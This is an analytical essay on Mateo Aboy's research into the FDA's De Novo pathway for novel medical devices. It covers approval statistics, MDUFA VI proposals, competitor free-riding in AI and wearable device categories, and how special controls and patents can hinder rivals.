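# Mateo Aboy on the FDA's De Novo pathway and new AI medical devices

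## The De Novo pathway and what Aboy's study counted

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses De Novo classification to authorize new kinds of low- or moderate-risk medical devices when no older product exists to compare them with. A successful application creates a new device category that later companies can enter by a quicker route, though under rules the first company may have helped to shape. Apple's electrocardiogram (ECG) app for its watch reached the market this way, as did many new laboratory tests.

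Mateo Aboy works at the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences (LML) at the University of Cambridge. Aboy wrote a 2020 article in *Nature Biotechnology*, "The FDA De Novo medical device pathway, patents and anticompetition", and a 2022 book chapter on the same theme with Jacob Sherkow, a law professor at the University of Illinois. Aboy published *Beyond the 510(k)* (2024), a study of 374 De Novo cases, with Cristina Crespo, also at the LML, and Ariel Stern, who studies digital health at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam.

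### Risk classes and the older routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as surgical trays. These need only general controls, which are the basic duties of every device maker, such as registration and truthful labelling. Class II covers moderate-risk products such as knee replacements. These also need special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device, such as a performance test or a clinical study. Class III covers high-risk products such as pacemakers.

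The maker of a Class III device normally has to obtain premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, by proving with evidence about the device itself that it is safe and effective. Most Class II devices, and some in Class I, take an easier route called 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The maker compares the new device with a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and the FDA decides whether the two are substantially equivalent. Two devices are substantially equivalent if they have the same intended use and either the same technological characteristics or differences that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The first predicates were devices already on sale in 1976, when Congress first gave the FDA authority over devices. Aboy and colleagues report that the FDA has cleared or approved more than 155,000 devices since then, about 99% of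 them through 510(k).

Comparison with an older product works well for a slightly better blood pressure cuff but badly for a new kind of device. Until 1997, if the FDA found a device not equivalent to any predicate, the device automatically went into Class III, whatever its real risk, and the maker needed a PMA. Companies therefore had reason to present even novel devices as near copies of older ones, and to avoid large innovations altogether. This reasoning is persuasive, but Aboy and colleagues don't count the devices that makers disguised or dropped, so their work doesn't show how large the effect was.

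### From last resort to direct request

Congress created the De Novo process in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 as an intermediate route between 510(k) and PMA. For the first 15 years, a company could request De Novo classification only after it had submitted a 510(k) against the closest predicate it could find and the FDA had rejected the comparison. Aboy and colleagues count ten or fewer De Novo cases in any year before 2012.

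That year Congress allowed companies to make a De Novo request directly, without first submitting an unsuccessful 510(k). On 30 October 2017 the FDA published guidance on how it would handle these requests. On 9 September 2019 it added guidance on acceptance review, in which it checks that a request is complete before reviewing its substance.

Both ways in remain open, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency's web page on the pathway. When the FDA grants a request, several things follow:

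- The company may sell the device, which now sits in Class I or Class II.
- The FDA writes a new classification regulation for that type of device, normally with its own product code, the label under which the agency files devices of one type.
- For a Class II device, the FDA sets special controls that later devices of the type must also meet.
- The device can serve as a predicate, so the next maker of something similar can use 510(k).
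- The FDA publishes the order granting the request and a summary of the evidence behind it.

When the FDA declines a De Novo request, the device stays in Class III and the company cannot sell it. The company can then apply for a PMA, or collect more data and file a new De Novo request.

### The 2024 study and its results

Aboy, Crespo and Stern used three FDA databases of De Novo decisions, 510(k) clearances and PMAs. For the De Novo devices, they also read the classification orders and decision summaries from 1997 to August 2023. They recorded whether each device was for prescription or over-the-counter use, whether it was hardware, software or an in vitro diagnostic (a test on samples such as blood), and whether it contained algorithms such as machine learning. They did not publish the dataset but offer it on request.

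They found 374 cases, of which 371 led to a new product code. Before 2013, every case followed a failed 510(k), but 97.2% of the 180 cases from 2017 onwards were direct requests. The FDA took 338 days on average to decide (the median was 309), compared with 150 days for a 510(k) and 399 for a PMA over a similar period. Decision times ranged from under a month to more than 30 months. Two Apple Watch features, the ECG app and an irregular-rhythm alert, were among the fastest, at 28 and 33 days.

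Since 2017, 53.3% of the devices have been hardware, 25.9% in vitro diagnostics and 16.3% software as a medical device (SaMD), which is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware medical device. This strict definition understates how common software is, because roughly half of the hardware devices are also described as having a software component.

The FDA has averaged 26 De Novo decisions a year in recent years, compared with 2,929 clearances through 510(k). Aboy and colleagues call this comparison misleading, with good reason. A De Novo decision creates a new type of device, which the FDA can do only once for each type. A 510(k) clearance adds a product to an existing type, and there is no limit on the number of follow-on devices (later devices that enter a De Novo category through 510(k)). De Novo decisions would therefore be few even if the pathway caught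 every new kind of device.

Later in the paper, Aboy and his coauthors interpret the same two figures less carefully, taking them to mean that about 1% of device innovation happens at the level of categories and 99% is gradual improvement. That interpretation holds only if the FDA's categories track real novelty. Aboy and his coauthors acknowledge that they often do not, because makers still fit new products, including AI devices, into old categories.

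The ratio also depends heavily on the sample. Everhart, Foroughi and colleagues (2026), in *Two decades of growth and trends in the FDA authorization*, which Stern co-wrote, found 194 De Novo devices among the 47,712 that the FDA authorized from 2005 to 2024, or 0.4%. Their sample includes years before the FDA accepted direct De Novo requests. It also covers eight large specialties but not microbiology or neurology, which had the most De Novo devices in the 2024 study (14.4% and 11.2%).

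### Grants, not requests

The study gives inconsistent figures for the peak in requests, reporting a peak of 40 in 2017 in one passage and an all-time maximum of 44 in 2018 in another. The difference could come from counting by year of filing in one place and by year of decision in the other, but the study does not explain it.

The discrepancy matters because they credit the peak to the FDA's guidance. If the peak came in 2017, the guidance appeared only after ten months of that year had passed. A 2018 peak fits better if devices are counted by filing date. If they are counted by decision date, a device granted in 2018 after the median wait was filed between late February 2017 and late February 2018, so most of the devices granted in 2018 were probably filed before the guidance came out. The guidance may well have encouraged applicants, but the yearly counts are weak evidence that it did.

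The device data also have two smaller problems. The shares for hardware, diagnostics and software add up to 95.5%, and the authors don't explain the rest. No whole number of devices out of 180 gives either 25.9% or 16.3%, so the authors seem to have calculated these shares from a different total than the share of direct requests. They also give one FDA file number, DEN180042, for Apple's ECG app in the text and for the irregular-rhythm alert in a table. Those are separate devices in separate categories, and the five reported follow-on clearances could belong to either.

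A larger problem is that Aboy and colleagues say they analysed all the De Novo requests companies had submitted to the FDA, when they almost certainly analysed only the successful ones. The FDA posts granting orders and their summaries in its De Novo database but does not post withdrawal notices. The study also found 371 new product codes from 374 requests, which would be an astonishing success rate if those were all the requests submitted. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the agency received 69, 63 and 80 requests in fiscal years 2020, 2021 and 2022, far more than the 21 to 40 a year in the study. (The federal fiscal year runs from October to September.) The paper's introduction accurately describes its subject as devices that "came to market" through De Novo.

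The FDA's quarterly user-fee report of August 2026 gives the missing outcomes for recent years. It covers the agency's device center, which handles nearly all De Novo requests, and groups requests by the year they arrived.

| Fiscal year of receipt | Received | Accepted for review | Granted | Declined | Withdrawn | Deleted | Pending at 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 96 | 83 | 37 | 18 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
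| 2024 | 78 | 72 | 29 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| 2025 | 68 | 62 | 28 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 12 |

The FDA granted 66 (38%) of the 174 requests it received in fiscal 2023 and 2024. Some never reached review; in 2023, 28 of 93 files failed the first completeness check. That failure rate has fallen below 7%, and since October 2025 the agency has required nearly all applicants to use an electronic template that automates much of the checking.

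The study is a good census of the categories that De Novo has created, but a poor guide to how applicants fare. Most have failed in recent years, though a reader who took the 374 for all requests would conclude that they nearly always succeed. The mix of devices granted may also differ from the mix requested. In the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2025), the diagnostics office accounts for 20 of the 83 requests that the agency accepted from fiscal 2023 but only 5 of the 37 grants. A year later it had 18 of 72 accepted requests and 9 of 29 grants, so its share of grants was lower than its share of requests in the first year and higher in the second. The radiology office, which reviews imaging software, accepted eight requests over those two years and granted three.

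The average of 338 days also needs care, because waiting times have varied widely. In the FDA's figures, which include refusals and withdrawals, the average total time was 809 days for requests received in fiscal 2009. It stayed between 239 and 269 days for requests from 2013 to 2019, rose to 417 for 2021, when the pandemic was straining the agency, and fell to 245 for 2024. An applicant today can expect to wait eight or nine months. The order of the three routes has stayed the same, though, with fiscal 2023 averages of 127 days for a 510(k), 270 for De Novo and 302 for a PMA, close to the proportions that Aboy and colleagues found.

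### The forecast and the numbers since

Aboy and colleagues expected use of the pathway to stay in the range it had kept since 2017. They reasoned that new technology or new guidance brings a temporary rise in De Novo decisions. Follow-on devices then go through 510(k), and the yearly number falls back to the rate at which companies invent new kinds of device. Their forecast assumed that the FDA would not change how it judges substantial equivalence or start promoting De Novo. They thought a large rise in grants would more likely reflect a change in FDA practice than a surge of invention.

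The forecast of 21 to 40 grants a year has been right so far. The table shows 37, 29 and 28, and if the FDA grants all twelve requests still pending from fiscal 2025, that year's total will reach 40. Counting by calendar year of decision, the regulatory consultancy Emergo by UL reports from the device center's annual report that the FDA granted 27 De Novo requests in 2025, alongside 3,238 510(k) clearances and 41 PMAs. An unconfirmed figure of 47 grants for calendar 2024 would be a record and above the forecast range. The FDA's user-fee reports can't be used to check this figure because they sort grants by the year a request arrived. The forecast was also easy to meet because the top of its range is nearly twice the bottom.

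The number of De Novo requests has changed more than the number of grants. Companies submitted 97 requests to the two FDA centers that handle them in fiscal 2023, 78 in 2024 and 69 in 2025. According to the FDA, the 2025 figure was 10% below the average of the previous five years, while 510(k) submissions were 7% above their five-year average and PMA applications were 29% above theirs. The device center received another 48 De Novo requests in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, a slightly slower pace than the year before. De Novo requests have not increased with the recent growth in medical AI.

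### What MDUFA VI would change

Device companies pay the FDA fees to review their applications, and the agency commits to deadlines in return. Congress renews this arrangement, the Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA), every five years. The current version, MDUFA V, expires on 30 September 2027. In July 2026, the FDA (2026) announced a public meeting on proposals for MDUFA VI, which would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032.

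The draft agreement, FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, commits the agency to decide 90% of De Novo requests within 150 "FDA days", which exclude time spent waiting for the applicant to supply more information. The FDA has already been performing at this level. It decided 94%, 99% and 92% of the requests from fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025 on time, though some from 2025 are still open. The goal was 70% for fiscal 2025, rose to 80% for 2026 and is due to reach 90% in 2027. The professional society RAPS reports in *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency* that FDA officials are aiming for more consistent reviews, not shorter ones.

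The procedural changes matter more to applicants. From October 2027, the FDA would meet each new applicant within the first 30 FDA days for an overview of the request, unless both sides agree to skip the meeting. If it had not decided after 180 FDA days, it would discuss the outstanding problems with any applicant who asked, resources permitting. The draft also provides for a "not grantable" letter, which lists deficiencies and lets the applicant respond before the FDA decides. The FDA would then make a final decision within 75 days of the response, or 90 at the latest.

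The FDA also intends to adopt a new time limit for answering deficiencies, and the draft gives 360 days as an example. Applicants now have 180 days, with no extensions, and the agency deletes the request if it does not receive a complete answer. In each of the fiscal years 2023 to 2025, about two in five of the requests the FDA has decided spent at least 177 days waiting on the applicant. Time may be especially short for small companies, which made up 81% of De Novo submitters in fiscal 2025, compared with 51% of 510(k) submitters, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* fact sheet.

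The FDA deleted 33 requests across those three years, and a 360-day limit could prevent some deletions like these. Grants might then rise after 2027 without more invention or more companies applying, and average waiting times would probably rise too.

None of this is law yet. The FDA must send Congress a final version of the agreement by 15 January 2027, MedTech Dive reports, and Congress has to pass the legislation by the end of September. RAPS reports in *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* that a senior FDA official said in November 2026 that the midterm elections were unlikely to interfere with its passage.

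## The case that a De Novo decision helps competitors

A company that wins a De Novo decision opens the market to its rivals as well as to itself. Aboy and colleagues explain how this could leave the first company worse off than the ones that follow:

1. The first company has to produce the evidence that a new kind of device is safe and effective, and it waits longer for a decision than a 510(k) applicant would.
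2. Once the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for anyone, including direct competitors.
3. A competitor can then file a 510(k), which is simpler, faster and cheaper, and may not need any clinical data.

This is a free-riding problem, in which one company pays for something that others use for free. The pathway is also designed to make entry easier for followers. Aboy and Sherkow's *IP and FDA Regulation of De Novo Medical Devices* (2022) describes the hope that new kinds of device will arrive quickly through De Novo and that competitors will then bring out variations through 510(k). It is unclear whether easier entry for followers weakens the incentive to go first.

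### The comparison with generic drugs

Aboy and colleagues compare follow-on devices to generic drugs. A generic manufacturer does not repeat the brand-name company's clinical trials, and a 510(k) applicant can likewise rely on the FDA's earlier decision about the predicate. But the brand-name company first gets a period of market exclusivity in return for its clinical data. A De Novo holder gets no such period, so a rival can file as soon as the FDA grants the De Novo request.

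They conclude that this could discourage De Novo requests. A company might wait for someone else to go first, or present its device as a version of an older one and use 510(k) from the start. They expect the advantage of going second to be clearer for software, which is cheaper and faster to develop than hardware.

The comparison with generic drugs is also weaker than it looks. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, so the original trials apply to it directly. A follow-on device can use a different sensor or algorithm, in which case the first company's results show little about how well the new device works. The second company can rely on the existing category and the FDA's judgement that the risk is moderate, but it may still have to test its own product on patients.

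Aboy and colleagues say that followers enter most easily when the De Novo device reached the market without clinical studies. But in those cases the first company spent little on clinical evidence, so it loses less when competitors follow. It loses the most when it pays for a large trial and the FDA then lets followers skip theirs. Aboy and colleagues don't count how often that happens.

### Treatments: half had a follow-on device, a quarter had a rival

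Aboy and colleagues take their figure for missing clinical studies from a 2020 research letter by Johnston and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to MedTech Dive, the letter covers 63 moderate-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA authorized through De Novo from 2011 to 2019. Twelve of them (19%) had no pivotal study, meaning a main clinical trial designed to show that the device works. Half later served as a predicate for at least one 510(k) clearance.

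Aboy and colleagues apply the 19% figure, rounded to 20%, to De Novo devices in general, but Johnston and colleagues looked only at treatments, not diagnostic tests.

The one-half figure also overstates competition, because it includes new models from the original company. Johnston and colleagues found that only 16 of the 63 devices (25%) had a follow-on device from a competitor. For those 16, the median time from the De Novo decision to the first competitor's clearance was 364 days. So even without legal exclusivity, the typical first company had at least a year alone in its category. The true share with competitors is probably higher than 25%, because the researchers searched the 510(k) database in March 2020, when there had been little time for competitors to follow the 2019 devices.

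### The wait in high-risk categories

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern, who also co-wrote the 2024 study, found that the first company in a new device category spent 34% longer in regulatory approval than followers did. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies roughly 28 months against 21. Stern estimated the cost of such a delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier research on drugs had instead found regulatory advantages for early entrants.

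Stern also found that small firms were less likely to enter first. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among first entrants than among followers.

Aboy and colleagues cite this work as a parallel, but the numbers may not apply to De Novo. The research began in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014) as a study of high-risk devices, and the approvals date from 1977 to 2007, before companies could request De Novo classification directly. In a high-risk category, the follower normally needs a PMA too, with its own evidence, so the first company's extra wait can't come from using a slower route. Stern found that the extra wait had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that approval times fell once the FDA published objective guidelines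 for a type of device.

A De Novo decision changes both of these conditions. The follower takes a faster route than the first company did, and it knows from the special controls what the FDA wants to see. The first company's disadvantage in waiting time could easily exceed 34%. De Novo reviews take about twice as long as 510(k) reviews, though that comparison covers all 510(k)s and not just those for follow-on devices.

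The finding about small firms doesn't seem to carry over at all. Small companies make up a much larger share of De Novo submitters than of 510(k) submitters, so any cost of going first isn't limiting the pathway to large companies. The FDA's definition of a small company may differ from Stern's measure of financial constraint, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap in the opposite direction.

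### AI devices: many followers in a few categories

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on AI. It covers all 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, with decisions up to June 2026. Forty were De Novo grants, each with its own product code. The FDA later issued a total of 181 clearances through 510(k) under 22 of those codes.

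Age explains much of the difference between the codes with followers and those without. Of the 19 grants made before 2023, 16 had at least one later clearance. Only 6 of the 21 grants made since then had one, and many of the rest will probably gain followers in time.

The 181 clearances are also very unevenly spread. Alshahrani lists the six categories with the most:

| What the De Novo device does | Year of grant | Product code | Later 510(k) clearances |
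|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts specialists to a suspected stroke on a CT scan | 2018 | QAS | 85 |
| Helps diagnose breast disease on MRI | 2017 | POK | 21 |
| Detects polyps during colonoscopy | 2021 | QNP | 19 |
| Detects wrist fractures on X-rays | 2018 | QBS | 9 |
| Guides the user in taking heart ultrasound images | 2020 | QJU | 7 |
| Measures vital signs by camera | 2021 | QME | 6 |

These six codes account for 147 of the 181 clearances. The other 16 account for 34, or about two each. A company that opens a new AI category can expect some follow-on devices, but usually not many.

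The data fit Aboy and colleagues' expectation that software attracts followers more readily, but they are not a fair test of it. Among the older AI grants, 84% had a later clearance, compared with half of the therapeutic devices. However, the older AI devices had at least three and a half years to attract followers, while some of the therapeutic devices had only a few months. The AI devices also include hardware.

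Alshahrani's counts may overstate or understate how many competing devices followed a De Novo decision. They include later versions from the company that won the decision. One company can also account for many entries. Aidoc, an imaging-software maker, has 35 authorizations on the list but only six product names. The list is also incomplete, and it omits any follow-on device that the FDA hasn't identified as AI. A shared product code doesn't prove that the later company used the De Novo device as its predicate. The company might have used another follow-on device, and checking requires reading the individual 510(k) summary.

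### Stroke-triage software

The largest category began in February 2018 with ContaCT, made by Viz.ai (FDA file number DEN170073). The software examines CT scans of the brain's blood vessels for signs of a blockage in a large artery and alerts a stroke specialist if it finds any. The evidence was fairly modest. It consisted of a study of 300 cases and a comparison of notification times in 85 cases at two sites, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA device summaries.

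The FDA defined the new category broadly. When it announced the decision, it said that later triage software with the same intended use in medical imaging could go through 510(k). Its formal order, *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), names the device type after the software's function rather than a disease.

The FDA cleared software from a competitor, Aidoc, in the same category on 1 August 2018, less than six months after the De Novo decision. Innolitics records that Aidoc's product flags bleeding inside the skull, on a different kind of CT scan. Aidoc benefited from having a category in which it could use 510(k), but Viz.ai's clinical data were of little use to it because results on blocked arteries could not show that Aidoc's algorithm detects bleeding.

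Viz.ai then followed Aidoc into software for bleeding in the brain. In March 2020 the FDA cleared its product, Viz ICH, 79 days after receiving the application. Because the total of 85 includes Viz.ai's own product, it is not a count of rivals. The 27 manufacturer groups behind that total are a better measure, and if Viz.ai is one of them, 26 competitors have entered. New competitors are also still entering the market for the original use. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared iSchemaView's Rapid Vessel Occlusion.

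This is strong evidence that a De Novo decision can open a market, but weaker evidence of free-riding, because Viz.ai's studies were small and at least one early rival had little use for them.

### Samsung and Apple

Sleep apnoea software is a more direct test because the FDA's files confirm which predicate the rival used. On 31 May 2023, Samsung submitted a De Novo request for a smartwatch feature that looks for signs of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. The FDA granted the request and created the product code QZW. Apple applied for 510(k) clearance of a similar feature on 4 April 2024, and the FDA cleared it 162 days later, on 13 September. Apple named Samsung's device as the predicate in its 510(k) summary, which Innolitics republished.

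So Apple used its competitor's De Novo decision to take the shorter route, but it still did the clinical work. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Sleep Apnea Feature* sets special controls that require every later device of this type to be tested clinically in a representative group of people against an accepted sleep test. Apple enrolled 1,499 people in its study, compared with 620 in Samsung's.

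Apple would have needed its own data in any case, because its feature works differently. Samsung's software uses blood oxygen readings from two nights, while Apple's uses movement data collected over 30 days. Apple's feature caught 66.3% of people with moderate or severe sleep apnoea, compared with 82.7% for Samsung's. It was much better at avoiding false alarms, correctly giving no alert to 98.5% of people without moderate or severe apnoea, compared with 87.7% for Samsung's. The FDA still found the two substantially equivalent.

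The timing also suggests that Apple began developing its algorithm well before the FDA decided Samsung's request, rather than waiting for Samsung to do the work. Apple filed ten months after Samsung did, with an algorithm developed on more than 11,000 nights of recordings. Although writing code costs little, collecting data can be a large part of the cost of AI software like this, so a follower that has to collect its own data saves less.

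Samsung later benefited from Apple's clearance too. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared version 2.0 of Samsung's feature, which also runs on a ring. Samsung used its own De Novo device as the predicate but cited Apple's as a reference device, which supports part of the comparison. When Samsung lowered its minimum age from 22, it cited a new clinical study and Apple's clearance, which covered users from the age of 18. The ring detected fewer cases than Samsung's original watch feature, and Samsung compared the ring's performance with that of Apple's feature instead. The first company can therefore regain some of the advantage it gives competitors if it stays in the category.

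### Does the lack of exclusivity deter anyone?

None of this evidence shows that it does. Companies have never had exclusivity for De Novo data, yet they keep filing requests, many more than the FDA grants. Some companies clearly find it worthwhile to go first, perhaps because they value a year or more without competitors, or because they have no predicate and no better option.

However, continued use of the pathway doesn't show that the effect is zero, because companies that never filed don't appear in FDA records. With exclusivity, there might have been 60 grants a year, or still 30.

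The recent fall in De Novo requests is also inconclusive. Submissions through the other two routes did not fall in the same way, which is roughly what one would expect if companies were avoiding De Novo. But the lack of exclusivity predates the fall, so it can't explain the change by itself. Companies may simply have more predicates to choose from, partly because of earlier De Novo decisions.

A better test would compare types of device. If free-riding deters companies from applying, De Novo requests should be rarest where the first company needs an expensive trial and followers can expect to avoid one. Researchers could check this by matching the cost of each De Novo study with the special controls that followed and the evidence in later 510(k) summaries. Aboy and colleagues did not make this comparison. There is good evidence that rivals benefit from De Novo decisions, but until then it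 is a reasonable guess that this keeps companies from applying.

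## The case that a De Novo decision can keep competitors out

A De Novo decision gives rivals a predicate, but it also sets special controls they must meet, which the first company helps write. If the controls require an expensive study, followers lose much of the advantage of coming second. If the controls describe features that the first company has patented, followers may struggle to enter the market at all. Aboy has made both arguments, but the evidence for the one about studies is stronger.

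### Who writes the special controls

Nobody can be sure which controls a new device needs. Sherkow and Aboy, in *The FDA De Novo Medical Device Pathway, Patents, and Anticompetition* (2020), give the example of liquid bandages. A decade after these went on sale, they turned out to need special controls because heat from the skin was breaking down one ingredient into formaldehyde.

The company that developed a device usually knows the most about it, so since 2017 the FDA has asked De Novo applicants to propose special controls and explain why those controls are enough. The FDA still makes the decision, but Sherkow and Aboy object that an applicant has an interest in proposing controls that its rivals will find hard to meet.

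Aboy and his coauthors describe how a company that has run a large clinical study could argue that only a study like it shows that a device of this type is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, every follower has to run a comparable study, even though it is using 510(k). This already happens in some older categories, such as noninvasive blood pressure monitors, whose makers have to run clinical studies that follow international standards. Aboy and his coauthors compare the effect to long-term market exclusivity for the first company's data.

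The comparison is fair if it refers only to data exclusivity, which stops rivals from relying on the first company's studies but lets them enter the market if they run their own. A testing rule has much the same effect, although it also applies to the first company's own later products. The rule remedies free-riding because followers must pay for their own evidence, as the first company did. It harms competition only if the required study goes beyond what safety requires or costs more than smaller companies can afford.

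### Apple's ECG app

Apple's app (file number DEN180044, product code QDA) is the main example in the 2024 study. The app records a 30-second electrocardiogram (ECG) from the watch and looks for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm. It had no suitable predicate, partly because the existing ECG devices were prescription-only and Apple wanted to sell directly to consumers.

Apple supported its request with a study of 602 people at five sites, according to the FDA summary that Innolitics republishes. About half were in atrial fibrillation when they enrolled. Apple took a watch recording and a standard 12-lead ECG at the same time, and three cardiologists classified the recordings independently. The goals were a sensitivity of 90% (the share of atrial fibrillation cases the app catches) and a specificity of 92% (the share of people without it whom the app correctly classifies).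 The app achieved 98.3% and 99.6%, though these figures leave out recordings it could not read or classify.

The FDA then made clinical testing a special control for the whole category, which it wrote into its regulations with *Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022). A company that follows with a similar product must show that its software obtains an ECG good enough to display and analyse. It must also report the algorithm's sensitivity and either its specificity or the share of its positive results that are correct. Other controls require tests on recordings that experts have classified, and evidence that users understand the results.

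Aboy and colleagues use this case to illustrate how an applicant can influence the rules for its rivals. The rule resembles Apple's study, but they don't show which controls Apple proposed. The FDA might have required a study from later applicants anyway, since people use these apps without a doctor present. The rule is also less demanding than Apple's study. It sets no minimum for accuracy, participants or sites, and it omits Apple's goals of 90% and 92%.

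Five rivals have met the rule so far. Innolitics' *QDA · Electrocardiograph Software For Over-The-Counter Use* lists eight follow-on clearances up to June 2025, three for Samsung and one each for Apple, Fitbit, Garmin, WHOOP and Withings. The three companies that received clearances in 2020 all ran studies nearly as large as the original. One was Apple itself, which tested a new version of its app on 546 people, according to Innolitics' *K201525*.

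| ECG app | FDA decision | People in study | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (De Novo) | September 2018 | 602 | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Samsung | August 2020 | 544 | 98.1% | 100% |
| Fitbit | September 2020 | 475 | 98.7% | 100% |
| Apple (new version) | October 2020 | 546 | 98.5% | 99.3% |

So the rule made entry harder but did not keep competitors out. It may also have delayed them. Samsung's clearance came almost 23 months after Apple's De Novo decision, while the median wait for a first competitor was about a year among the treatments that Johnston and colleagues studied. But Samsung also needed a watch with suitable electrodes, and one category is not enough to separate the effect of the rule from that of the hardware.

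The 2024 study reports five clearances that relied on the ECG app, three for Apple and one each for Samsung and Fitbit. FDA records for the category also show five by August 2023, but two went to Samsung and one each to Apple, Fitbit and Garmin.

The error probably comes from confusing the ECG app with Apple's irregular-rhythm feature, which checks the pulse in the background. In one place, the study gives the ECG app that feature's file number and product code (QDB). FDA's *Photoplethysmograph analysis software for over-the-counter use* lists three clearances for Apple and one for Fitbit under that code. Adding Samsung's 2023 app, which combines an ECG with an irregular-rhythm notification, would match the study's breakdown exactly. The mistake doesn't change the argument much, since rivals have entered both categories.

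### Could a large dataset set the bar?

Aboy and colleagues suggest that the barrier could be higher for machine learning. Suppose the first company trains its algorithm on the largest private dataset in its field. The company might reach an accuracy that no rival with less data can match, and then persuade the FDA to require that accuracy, or even a dataset of that size, from everyone else. Even a rival with enough money might be unable to comply, because the data may not be for sale.

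They offer this as a hypothetical and give no real example. It is possible in principle, because special controls can include fixed numbers. The special controls for external pacemakers, for instance, limit the current to 200 milliamps. But the ECG rule only requires makers of later devices to measure and report how accurate their devices are.

The comparison with the predicate could also create an informal performance bar. Samsung's 510(k) summary, which Innolitics republishes, compares the accuracy of its ECG app with that of Apple's, and Samsung designed its clinical test to show that its app was no worse. A later app that performed much worse might have failed to show equivalence, even though no rule sets a minimum.

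The FDA has been flexible about performance, at least for wearables. It cleared Apple's sleep apnoea feature even though the feature caught far fewer cases than the predicate, Samsung's. It also granted Apple's De Novo request for the irregular-rhythm feature after a study of 226 people missed its main accuracy goal, according to Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*. Since the FDA accepted a missed goal from the first company, it is unlikely to hold followers rigidly to that company's best results.

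These are a few cases, all from large consumer brands that can collect plenty of data. A small company could be in a much worse position if its competitor had a hospital network's image archive. Aboy and his coauthors read the classification orders for every De Novo device in their sample, so they could have counted how many categories set a minimum accuracy or dataset size. They don't report that count, so the hypothetical is plausible but untested.

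### The patent trap

The patent argument came first. Sherkow and Aboy describe a strategy in which a company patents the core technology of its device and then proposes special controls that depend on that technology. If a competitor tells the FDA that it uses the same technology, it appears to admit that it infringes the patent. If it says that its technology is different, the FDA may find that its device is not substantially equivalent. They conclude that this leaves competitors with "an impossible path toward entry".

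*IP and FDA Regulation of De Novo Medical Devices* adds that the 510(k) filing itself could help the patent holder. The filing may have to include engineering drawings, chemical formulas and software details, which together could show the patent holder how to prove its case.

The second option is more feasible than this suggests, because a follower with different technology can still qualify if it raises no different safety questions. Lewin (2012), in *Medical Device Innovation in America*, reports that 86% of the devices found equivalent from 2005 to 2007 had the same technological characteristics as their predicates, so about one in seven did not.

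Sherkow and Aboy mention this test in 2020 but leave it out when they describe the follower's choice. They address it in their 2022 chapter, where they argue that a follower with different technology still has to match the predicate's performance, and is trapped again if the special controls and the patents both cover that performance. This is right when the patented method is the only way to meet a control. If a control describes a result and the patent covers one way of achieving it, the follower can look for another way.

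Looking for another way has its own risks, because a company that departs from an established design may be sued if the new design injures someone. Sherkow and Aboy cite research by the legal scholar Christopher Buccafusco on wheelchairs, whose makers kept to the established design long after the main patents had expired, partly because they feared liability. A faulty insulin pump is more dangerous than a faulty wheelchair, so the makers of De Novo devices may be even more cautious.

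### What a 510(k) filing proves in court

US courts have mostly rejected the other part of this argument, that a company admits patent infringement by claiming its device is substantially equivalent to a patented one. In *Innovative Therapies v. Kinetic Concepts* (2010), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, noted that courts had repeatedly refused to treat such claims as admissions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), writing for the law firm Finnegan, give two reasons. The FDA compares the safety and effectiveness of two products, while a patent court compares one product with the wording of a patent, element by element. Two devices can also be equally safe without sharing the patented invention.

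Specific statements in a filing are a different matter. Raciti, Marks and Christie (2017), also for Finnegan, describe cases in which they helped the patent holder:

- In *Bard v. Gore*, a jury found that Gore's artificial blood vessel infringed a patent. Bard's expert had relied on Gore's statement to the FDA that its product had the same physical structure and tissue ingrowth as one already on sale. The court let the verdict stand because the expert had used these details and not the general claim of equivalence.
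- In *Medisim v. BestMed* (2012), the court had serious doubts about an expert's analysis but allowed the testimony because the 510(k) evidence behind it was strong. It later refused to decide the case for BestMed without a trial, partly because the filings described the two devices as "technically identical".

Competitors also face some risk under the doctrine of equivalents, which lets a court find infringement when a product differs only trivially from what a patent describes. In *Intendis v. Glenmark*, a 2016 drug case, the generic manufacturer Glenmark had replaced two patented ingredients with another but told the FDA that they all did the same job. The Federal Circuit held Glenmark to that statement. Lewin notes that courts had not ruled out using a 510(k) filing in a similar way.

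Filings can also help the follower. Zhang and colleagues point out that a company that tells the FDA how its device differs from the predicate can use the same statement to defend against a patent claim. The practical advice is to describe the technology carefully and limit any claim of equivalence to safety and effectiveness.

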